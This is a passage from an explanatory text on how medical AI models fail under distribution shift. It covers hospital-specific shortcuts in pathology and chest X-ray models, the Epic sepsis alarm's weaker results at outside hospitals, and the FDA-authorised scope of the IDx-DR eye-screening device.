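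D'Amour and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for this than the WILDS runs, whose accuracy on the training hospitals also varied. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On the heavily pixelated images from ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

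Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more in AUROC on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The unfamiliar camera's test set was smaller (287 photographs against 3,712), but that didn't account for the difference. A hospital that tests one copy therefore learns little about another, even if the vendor trained both in the same way.

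### How a model can recognise the hospital

Laboratories use different staining procedures and fluids, so the same tissue comes out in different colours. Images also differ between scanners. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the five Camelyon hospitals used the same model of scanner and the other two each used a different make.

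In Camelyon17-WILDS, each hospital contributes equal numbers of patches with and without tumour, so recognising the hospital doesn't help a model predict the answer. The model presumably loses accuracy at a new hospital because it relies on a rule that depends partly on colour and fails when the colours change. Where disease is more common at one hospital than another, the hospital itself can also become a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

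*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on data from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both together, but never on Indiana's pneumonia cases.

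| Trained on | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The highest score, an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, is the most misleading. When Zech and colleagues scored the same model on each hospital separately, it reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled score is higher because it also counts comparisons between patients from different hospitals. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the patients without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reaches an AUROC of 0.861. How common a disease is does not affect AUROC within one population, but differences in prevalence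 do affect it when a tester pools two populations that the model can tell apart.

A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token wouldn't have hidden the source, because in a sample of NIH images, almost three quarters of the regions the network divided each picture into were enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence.

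To show that the difference in disease rates was inflating the scores, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the internal AUROC was 0.739 and the Indiana AUROC was 0.732. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC was 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The evidence is strong that the gap between internal and external scores grew, but weaker that the Indiana scores fell, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

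The small Indiana sample also makes the first table harder to interpret. For the models trained on one hospital, the drop in Indiana was not statistically significant. The jointly trained model had the highest Indiana score of the three, so adding a second hospital may have helped there, though it inflated the internal score far more. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the labels, because the software used to label Mount Sinai's reports was more likely to count a possible pneumonia as a case.

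The shortcut is still available within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta, and its emergency department used Fujifilm ones. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### Training methods that use the hospital labels

An obvious way to make a model less dependent on the hospital is to label each training patch with its hospital and penalise that dependence. Koh and colleagues tried three such methods on Camelyon17-WILDS. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the statistics of the network's internal features. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between hospitals. Group DRO concentrates on the hospital where the model does worst. On the fifth hospital, CORAL scored 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and group DRO 68.4%, compared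 with 70.3% for standard training. None of the methods helped, though the spread between runs was six to eight points, so the smaller differences mean little. For CORAL and IRM, tuning on the fourth hospital had picked the weakest penalty available. Across all ten WILDS datasets, the only clear improvement was on the online comments, where the groups were already in the training data.

DomainBed, a set of seven image collections that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020, had led to the same conclusion. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, carefully implemented standard training matched or beat many of the specialised methods. Earlier papers had often reported gains from such methods, but the DomainBed results suggest that some of those gains came from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. These results don't show that robust training is impossible. With three training hospitals,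 a general-purpose method has very little evidence about which differences between hospitals are irrelevant.

Knowing the particular shift is more useful. In stain augmentation, the developer randomly alters the colours of the training images so that colour becomes a less reliable clue. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which this closed the gap on a dataset made from the same slides. Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation greatly reduced the spread in accuracy at the unseen hospital but didn't eliminate it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make a model's accuracy at the training hospitals a better predictor of its accuracy at the new one.

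### Large pathology models still encode the hospital

Most developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of unlabelled slide images. The model converts each image patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models with older networks. It found that the foundation models were consistently more robust to realistic image changes and performed better on data unlike their training data. Mid-sized foundation models did as well as the largest.

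The hospital is still in the embeddings. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 patches of five tissue types from five centres and trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of ten models. With Phikon-v2, a classifier named the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the tissue type 83% of the time. *PathoROB*, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, covers 34 centres. It looks at the patches whose embeddings are closest to a given patch and computes

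robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts neighbours of the same biological class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. An index of 1 means that biology always wins, and 0 means that the centre does. Kömen and colleagues' scores for 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, as reported in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Models with more training data tended to score higher.

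Those figures are averages over three datasets, one of which uses Camelyon slides. On the Camelyon dataset, Filiot and colleagues measured 0.799 for Virchow2, 0.544 for UNI2-h and 0.019 for Phikon-v2. For Phikon-v2, about 98% of the neighbours that the index counts came from the same hospital but were a different kind of tissue. Its embeddings of slides from the three hospitals that shared a scanner model formed a single cluster, which suggests that the scanner affected the embeddings more than the laboratory's stain did.

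Newer work reduces the problem by fine-tuning the models themselves. Filiot and colleagues, who work for a pathology company, raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's Camelyon score from 0.019 to 0.702, without using the Camelyon hospitals for fine-tuning. They did not publish their method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open method that uses tissue a laboratory had stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. It trains the model to give the same spot similar embeddings under different conditions. After fine-tuning, six of the seven models scored near 0.9 on the PathoROB index. The researchers also used that index to choose which version of each model to keep, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

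The effect on diagnosis is less clear. De Jong and colleagues found that the neighbours responsible for misclassified patches came from the patch's own centre far more often than the 20% expected by chance. For Phikon-v2's closest neighbours, the figure was more than 95%. But the task was to identify which organ ordinary tissue came from, which pathologists don't need help with. In the open fine-tuning study, the index rose by up to 0.37, while the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same benchmark changed by at most half a point. A model can therefore encode the hospital without making many more mistakes. The risk is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, as they were in Zech's.

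Calibration can also vary between scanners. The same study cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different scanners. AUROC stayed largely stable, but the predicted probabilities shifted. A clinic that treats everyone above a fixed probability could then treat a patient differently because of the scanner, and reporting only AUROC would not reveal this.

### What a held-out hospital allows a developer to claim

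The fifth hospital supplied 85,054 test patches. If the patches were independent, the sampling error on its 70.3% accuracy would be under 0.2 points. But they all come from one hospital, so the sample size for a claim about new hospitals in general is one. Accuracy at the two held-out hospitals differed by almost 15 points, and Koh and colleagues warn that testing on a single outside hospital may be insufficient.

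Testing a model at a few hospitals gives only weak evidence of how badly it could do at the next one. Suppose a developer tests a finished model at n hospitals drawn at random from those that might buy it. If all n + 1 hospitals are ranked by the model's score, the next hospital is equally likely to take any place, so the chance that the model does worse there than at every hospital tested is 1/(n + 1). That is 50% after one hospital and 33% after two, and getting it down to 5% takes 19. This calculation assumes a random sample, but Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Its score may be pessimistic for a typical Dutch hospital, and it does not set a lower limit for scores at hospitals elsewhere.

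A developer with this result could truthfully write that the model scored 70% on patches from ten slides at one hospital outside the training set, and name the tissue, the stain and the scanner. Describing the model as "validated for use at new hospitals" would go beyond the evidence. The developer should also identify the exact version of the model, since a retrained copy might score several points higher or lower, and report that half of the test patches contained tumour, since the PPV would be lower wherever tumour is rarer.

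The scope can usefully specify the scanner and the staining procedure, because a laboratory knows both before it runs the model. A developer could limit the model to tested combinations of the two and require laboratories that use other combinations to check it on their own labelled slides first. The experiment with one extra slide suggests that retraining on such slides could also improve the model. Retraining would produce a new model, however, so the laboratory would need to keep some slides back to test it.

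## A hospital sepsis alarm that did worse than its fact sheet

The tumour detectors in WILDS were research models that weren't used in patient care. The Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of US hospitals when a University of Michigan team published a test in 2021 in which it performed worse than its documentation reported.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but no single test confirms the condition, and doctors often can't be sure who had it until afterwards. Epic Systems sells electronic health record software that many US hospitals use. The company's sepsis model uses data from those records to warn staff about patients at risk.

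Version 1 was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100. Its inputs were demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*). The software recalculated the score several times an hour and raised an alert when it reached a threshold the hospital chose. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The fact sheet, which only Epic's customers can open, gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis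 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

### Results at other hospitals

The Michigan team tested version 1 on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They used clinical criteria to decide who had sepsis and counted only scores from before onset. The AUROC was 0.63. With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its PPV was 12% (843/6,971), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an alarm could help most.

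A later study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest at the two where fewer than 5% did. Prevalence alone doesn't affect AUROC, but a hospital with more sepsis probably also has sicker patients without sepsis, who are harder to distinguish from those with it.

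Patel and colleagues pooled these results in a meta-analysis and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). This figure has limited generality because nine of the 11 sites belong to one hospital network, and the other two are the same Michigan hospital in overlapping periods. The average is also a poor guide to performance at another hospital, because 99.7% of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance.

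Something systematic probably lowered the scores at the nine hospitals, since bad luck in the choice of sites is a poor explanation for the gap. If all three of Epic's sites scored at least 0.76, and all twelve sites were random draws from the same pool, Epic's three would take the top three places only once in 220 times. The nine hospitals share a network, so they count for less than nine independent draws, which weakens this evidence.

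### A target made from billing codes

In an interview for Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices differ between hospitals. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

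Version 1 did better at new hospitals when billing codes were used to identify sepsis. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, tested it at five Colorado hospitals in 2017 and measured an AUROC of 0.73. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that another study using billing codes found 0.83. The meta-analysis includes neither result.

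The Colorado hospitals also had a PPV of 44%, compared with 12% at Michigan. Much of this difference is due to label shift. Sepsis codes appeared in 18% of the Colorado stays, whereas 6.6% of the Michigan stays met the clinical criteria. The Colorado figures imply a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of about 81%. With those values, the PPV at Michigan's sepsis rate would be about 20%. Most of the remaining drop comes from Michigan's lower sensitivity.

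Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of the definition directly, using the model's newer version 2. They ran it on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and the PPV at a threshold of 9 was about 6%, 11% or 7%.

Epic disputed the Michigan study, arguing in part that a hospital could choose a higher threshold, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more than the 67% of sepsis cases it had already missed, and the AUROC would stay at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The disagreement over the definition of sepsis is more serious. Singh accepted that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis and said that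 the two sides define the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

### Antibiotics as an input

A doctor who suspects sepsis prescribes antibiotics. The prescription enters the record and raises the model's score, which triggers an alert to the doctor who already suspected sepsis. In old records this looks like successful prediction, because the prescription often comes before the patient meets the formal criteria. Zech and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in X-rays, but here the clue comes from the doctor the model is supposed to help.

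In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much version 1 depended on such clues. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
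| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any related order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (which checks the blood for a warning sign of sepsis) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before those orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

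Part of that last drop occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay, which would make any model do worse. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison suggests that more than half of the Epic model's drop came from having to predict early, and the rest from its reliance on information about treatment.

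Alerts came late elsewhere too. In Colorado, the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) reported in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the median warning time in two Houston emergency departments was zero minutes.

It's still unclear whether version 1 helped patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% once alerts began. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified patients by billing code, and a hospital paying more attention to sepsis will also record milder cases. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients didn't get antibiotics any sooner.

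### Distribution shift or a wrong target

It is more useful to call the change in the definition of sepsis a wrong target than a concept shift, although it fits the description of concept shift because the correct answer for the same patient record changes. Scoring version 1 against clinical criteria would probably have lowered its AUROC at Epic's own three sites too. A developer can find a wrong target in its own data by scoring the model against the outcome that users care about, but needs data from somewhere else to find a distribution shift.

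The wrong target could account for the whole AUROC gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between the fact sheet and Michigan. Within a single hospital, with the same patients and model, discarding the scores from after the onset of sepsis lowered the AUROC by 0.25. This shows how much the choice of scores can matter, but it doesn't mean that Epic counted scores up to discharge.

The spread between hospitals looks more like real distribution shift. The nine hospitals differed by 0.18 while running the same model.

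Even within one institution, the signs of sepsis vary by department. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association across all nine departments. Some of that difference may be due to patient numbers, since smaller groups produce fewer significant results.

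The model may also have become less accurate over time. Kamran and colleagues note that US quality measures now reward hospitals for treating suspected sepsis early. If doctors now prescribe antibiotics on weaker suspicion than they did in 2013 to 2015, a prescription is weaker evidence of sepsis than it was then, and a model with fixed weights will give it too much importance.

Ostermayer and colleagues attribute part of the poor result in Houston to the patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and on low incomes, but they give no accuracy figures by group to support this. Their choice of time window also had a large effect on the result. The positive predictive value was 7.6% when they counted only sepsis within six hours of an alert, and 31.4% when they counted sepsis at any point in the stay.

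Scoring version 1 at its three original sites against clinical criteria would be the cleanest way to separate the causes, but none of these studies did so. On the available evidence, the wrong target probably explains most of the drop in performance between the fact sheet and Michigan, while most of the differences between hospitals are probably due to distribution shift.

### Version 2 and local retraining

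Epic released version 2 in 2022, replacing the logistic regression with boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. It also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both signs of a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain version 2 on their own records, and Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

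Those figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had retrained the model on its own data. To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV |
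|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at all four. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also depended less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, version 2's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03.

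These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study included people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to recognise as free of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, such visits made up 68% of encounters. The AUROC there was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

The results also don't show how much local retraining helped, because all four systems had retrained the model locally and Epic had changed the target and the algorithm at the same time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local retraining at three hospitals near Boston and still got an AUROC of 0.86. Their method differed somewhat, but the result suggests that much of the improvement came from the better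 target and algorithm.

Version 2 also has a scope condition that software can enforce. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, because they are otherwise unreliable. The four systems followed this advice, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to 42% (0.60 × 0.70). The condition prevents bad predictions, but a hospital that is slow with blood tests gets no warning for many of its patients.

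### Why one printed threshold is unsafe

Michigan would catch fewer than the intended 60% of cases if it adopted Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory's staff would receive many more false alarms than necessary at Michigan's threshold of 14. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for evaluation. That threshold is too high for Michigan to reach 60% and lower than the other three systems need.

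A score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% risk of sepsis, because the score is not a probability. Local retraining also gives each hospital a different set of trees, so the same score can mean a different risk at each. As with the pathology slides from different scanners, this doesn't show up in AUROC. Halving every score at a hospital would leave AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 30 would then catch only patients who had scored at least 60.

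The best threshold can also differ within one health system. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity for all encounters, and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The best threshold also depends on how many alerts the staff can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examined Epic's scores for 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals and found that a model with a higher AUROC can be less effective in practice once staff capacity is taken into account.

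Even a well-chosen threshold leaves many false alarms, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing repeat alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert suppressed a later true one. A hospital therefore needs to test the silencing rule together with the model.

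### Sepsis Watch in a second health system

Duke University Hospital built its own alarm, Sepsis Watch, and a team of clinicians and engineers designed the workflow around it. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) tested the model on data from a later period, which checks for changes over time but not for differences between hospitals. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes the alarm's introduction, says the work had not shown how well the system would do outside the emergency department or at other institutions.

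In 2025, researchers filled part of that gap by testing Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Summa Health, a community health system. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes the test. Wong and colleagues cite this validation when they rank version 2 of Epic's model below Sepsis Watch on overall accuracy.

The comparison favours Sepsis Watch because it was tested in emergency departments, where sepsis is easiest to predict. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 had an AUROC for sepsis within eight hours of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The Summa test also used old records, so it couldn't measure how staff would respond to the alerts. It does support the claim that Sepsis Watch can work in emergency departments outside Duke, which is narrower and better tested than Epic's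 claim.

### Monitoring drift when outcomes come late

A model that passes a local test can still deteriorate when patients or medical practice change, which engineers call drift. COVID-19 was an abrupt example. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and during the pandemic and found that they rose when the disease arrived. The rise is not surprising, because severe COVID-19 shares signs such as fever and rapid breathing with sepsis.

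Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as patients without it, despite a large difference in alerts. A hospital that monitored only AUROC could therefore have missed the change in alerts, which its nurses noticed at once.

A hospital can see alert counts, the distribution of scores and the share of missing inputs the same day. These can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate. To measure accuracy, the hospital needs to know which patients developed sepsis, and that takes longer. Billing codes arrive after discharge, and clinical definitions depend on tests and treatments spread over several days.

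Small case numbers further delay the detection of a failing model. MetroHealth had about 34 sepsis cases a week in the four-system study. With a true sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error on one week's figure is about 16 percentage points, so a fall to 50% would look like chance. Pooling 13 weeks reduces the margin to about 5 points, but by then the model may have been failing for three months. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in weekly AUROC over 24 weeks, but they had about 240 cases a week, far more than most hospitals.

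Alerts can also change the outcomes used to judge them. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders may make a patient with failing organs meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert counts as correct. If early treatment prevents organ failure, a useful alert counts as false. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 went live, which is reassuring, but the two effects could have offset each other. Retraining on such data could build the distortion into the next model. Hiding a model's scores from staff while it is tested avoids the problem, but a hospital can't do this with an alarm it already relies on.

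### What the fact sheet needed to say

For Michigan to foresee its result, the fact sheet needed to explain what the 0.76 to 0.83 measured. Epic could have supplied the following from its own data:

- The target: stays that the hospital billed as sepsis, with onset dated to the clinician's first intervention.
- The inputs that depend on a clinician's judgement, above all antibiotics.
- Accuracy before the first related order, as well as before the recorded onset.
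- Separate results for each site and type of ward, with the sepsis rate at each.
- Sensitivity, PPV and the number of alerts at each recommended threshold.

The first three would have revealed that the target was wrong without outside data, and a later US rule on labels for such tools partly overlaps with them. The other two would have let a hospital compare its patients with Epic's and estimate its own PPV, but not predict the model's AUROC there.

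The fact sheet should therefore also have required hospitals to run the model silently on their own patients before using it, and to set the threshold from the results. About 400 sepsis cases are enough to measure a sensitivity near 60% to within 5 percentage points. At the rate in the 2021 study, Michigan would have collected that many in about seven weeks.

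## An eye-screening device authorised for named patients and a named camera

IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. Unlike the fact sheet for Epic's sepsis alarm, its stated scope is public, and a regulator reviewed that scope before the device went on sale.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for the disease in ordinary doctors' offices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first AI system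 in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. "More than mild" includes swelling at the centre of the retina, and a patient with that result should see an eye specialist.

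### The indications, item by item

A medical device's indications for use state its purpose and the patients it is meant for. The FDA's decision summary, available through Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, sets four conditions.

- The patient is an adult. The trial enrolled people aged 22 and over, and the FDA used no data on children. Younger retinas often reflect more light, which software can mistake for the fatty deposits that the disease leaves. This is a covariate shift, and it probably explains why specificity in the trial was higher for people over 65.
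- The patient has a diagnosis of diabetes. This guards against label shift. If only one person in 1,000 had the disease, the specificity measured in the trial would imply about 93 false alarms for each true case.
- The patient has no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Patients with a diagnosis tend to have more advanced disease, and some have scars from laser treatment. The trial excluded anyone with a history of laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery, so it gives no evidence about such eyes.
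- The camera is a Topcon NW400. Cameras differ in colour, sharpness and field of view, and the eye-disease models that D'Amour and colleagues tested became less consistent on an unfamiliar type of camera.

The labelling also restricts the device to patients without visual symptoms, and The Hospitalist lists pregnancy among the exclusions. Retinopathy can worsen quickly during pregnancy, so a correct negative result may soon be out of date. The software might detect nothing abnormal in the photograph, so a person has to apply this exclusion.

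The device screens only for diabetic retinopathy. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the device flagged only five of them. According to the label, doctors should arrange glaucoma checks separately.

### The trial behind the label

IDx, the maker, funded a trial at ten US primary care sites in 2017. It enrolled 900 people, and 892 completed it. Existing staff with no experience of eye photography ran the device after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and cross-sectional scans with a different camera, and experts at a reading centre graded them without seeing the device's result. The experts could grade the images from 852 participants.

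| Device result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |

The device gave a result for 819 of the 852 participants (96.1%). Among those 819, its sensitivity was 87.4% (173/198) and its specificity was 89.5% (556/621). The headline figures of 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity come from a statistical model that corrects the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of people with high blood sugar.

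Abràmoff and colleagues say the device exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The sensitivity estimate was above 85%, but the 95% confidence interval (81.8% to 91.2%) extends below that target, and the trial formally tested only whether sensitivity exceeded 75%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Much of the difference probably comes from the trial's stricter reference standard, because its experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the device did, while the laboratory dataset's experts graded the same photographs as the software.

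The FDA's rules for this type of device require clinical data that support the indications, collected under the expected conditions of use. The people a maker recruits for its studies therefore largely determine which patients it can claim the device serves. For example, a maker that wants to include teenagers has to provide evidence about them.

The label doesn't exactly match the trial population, because it has no restriction by ethnicity and only 12 of the 819 people analysed were Asian. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the lesions look the same in every ethnic group, so detectors built around those lesions should work across groups. This covariate-shift assumption is plausible here, but 12 people are too few to test it. The trial found no significant difference between sites, but each site had only about 20 people with the disease, so the margin of error on one site's sensitivity was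 about 15 percentage points.

Of the trial's results, the positive predictive value (PPV) of 73% applies least well to other clinics. About 24% of the participants had the disease, partly because of the targeted recruitment. At a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the trial's headline sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of about 51%.

### A poor photograph gets no result

IDx-DR enforces one part of its scope in software. Before the diagnostic program runs, a separate program checks that the photographs show the right area of the retina and have adequate focus, colour balance and exposure.

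1. The operator took the four photographs and submitted them.
2. If the software rejected them, the operator tried again, up to three attempts in all.
3. If the third attempt failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and made up to three more.
4. If those failed too, the patient got no diagnostic result.

About 65% of participants succeeded at the first attempt, and 24% needed the drops. The 96.1% figure therefore applies to clinics that have eye drops and time to use them.

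Ten of the 33 people without a result had the disease, a rate at least as high as among everyone else. A clinic that sent all 33 home would find 173 of the 208 people with the disease (83%), while one that referred all 33 to a specialist would find 183 (88%). The label requires an immediate retest or a referral, so the device's sensitivity in practice depends partly on whether staff follow that instruction.

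The 73 people without a full analysis also differed from the rest. Among them, 48% had a cloudy or ungradable lens, often a sign of cataract, compared with 10% of the rest, and 47% were Black, compared with 28%. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of those two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. Most of the 73 lacked a reading-centre grade, so the device's quality check can't be the only reason they were left out.

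The check works like a narrow out-of-distribution detector. It tests the quality of the photograph but not whether the device is authorised for the patient, so a sharp picture of a pregnant woman's retina would pass.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system has a similar check. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images.

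Lighting was a major cause. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes the retina easier to photograph, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Nurses at the others used whatever room was available and had many patients to screen. Slow internet connections also delayed the uploads. A scope statement that named only the patients and the camera would not have covered these differences in buildings and equipment.

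Some nurses could read images that the system rejected because of a little blur or a dark patch. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another site on another day and losing wages. Nurses found this frustrating when they saw no sign of disease, and some discouraged patients from joining the study.

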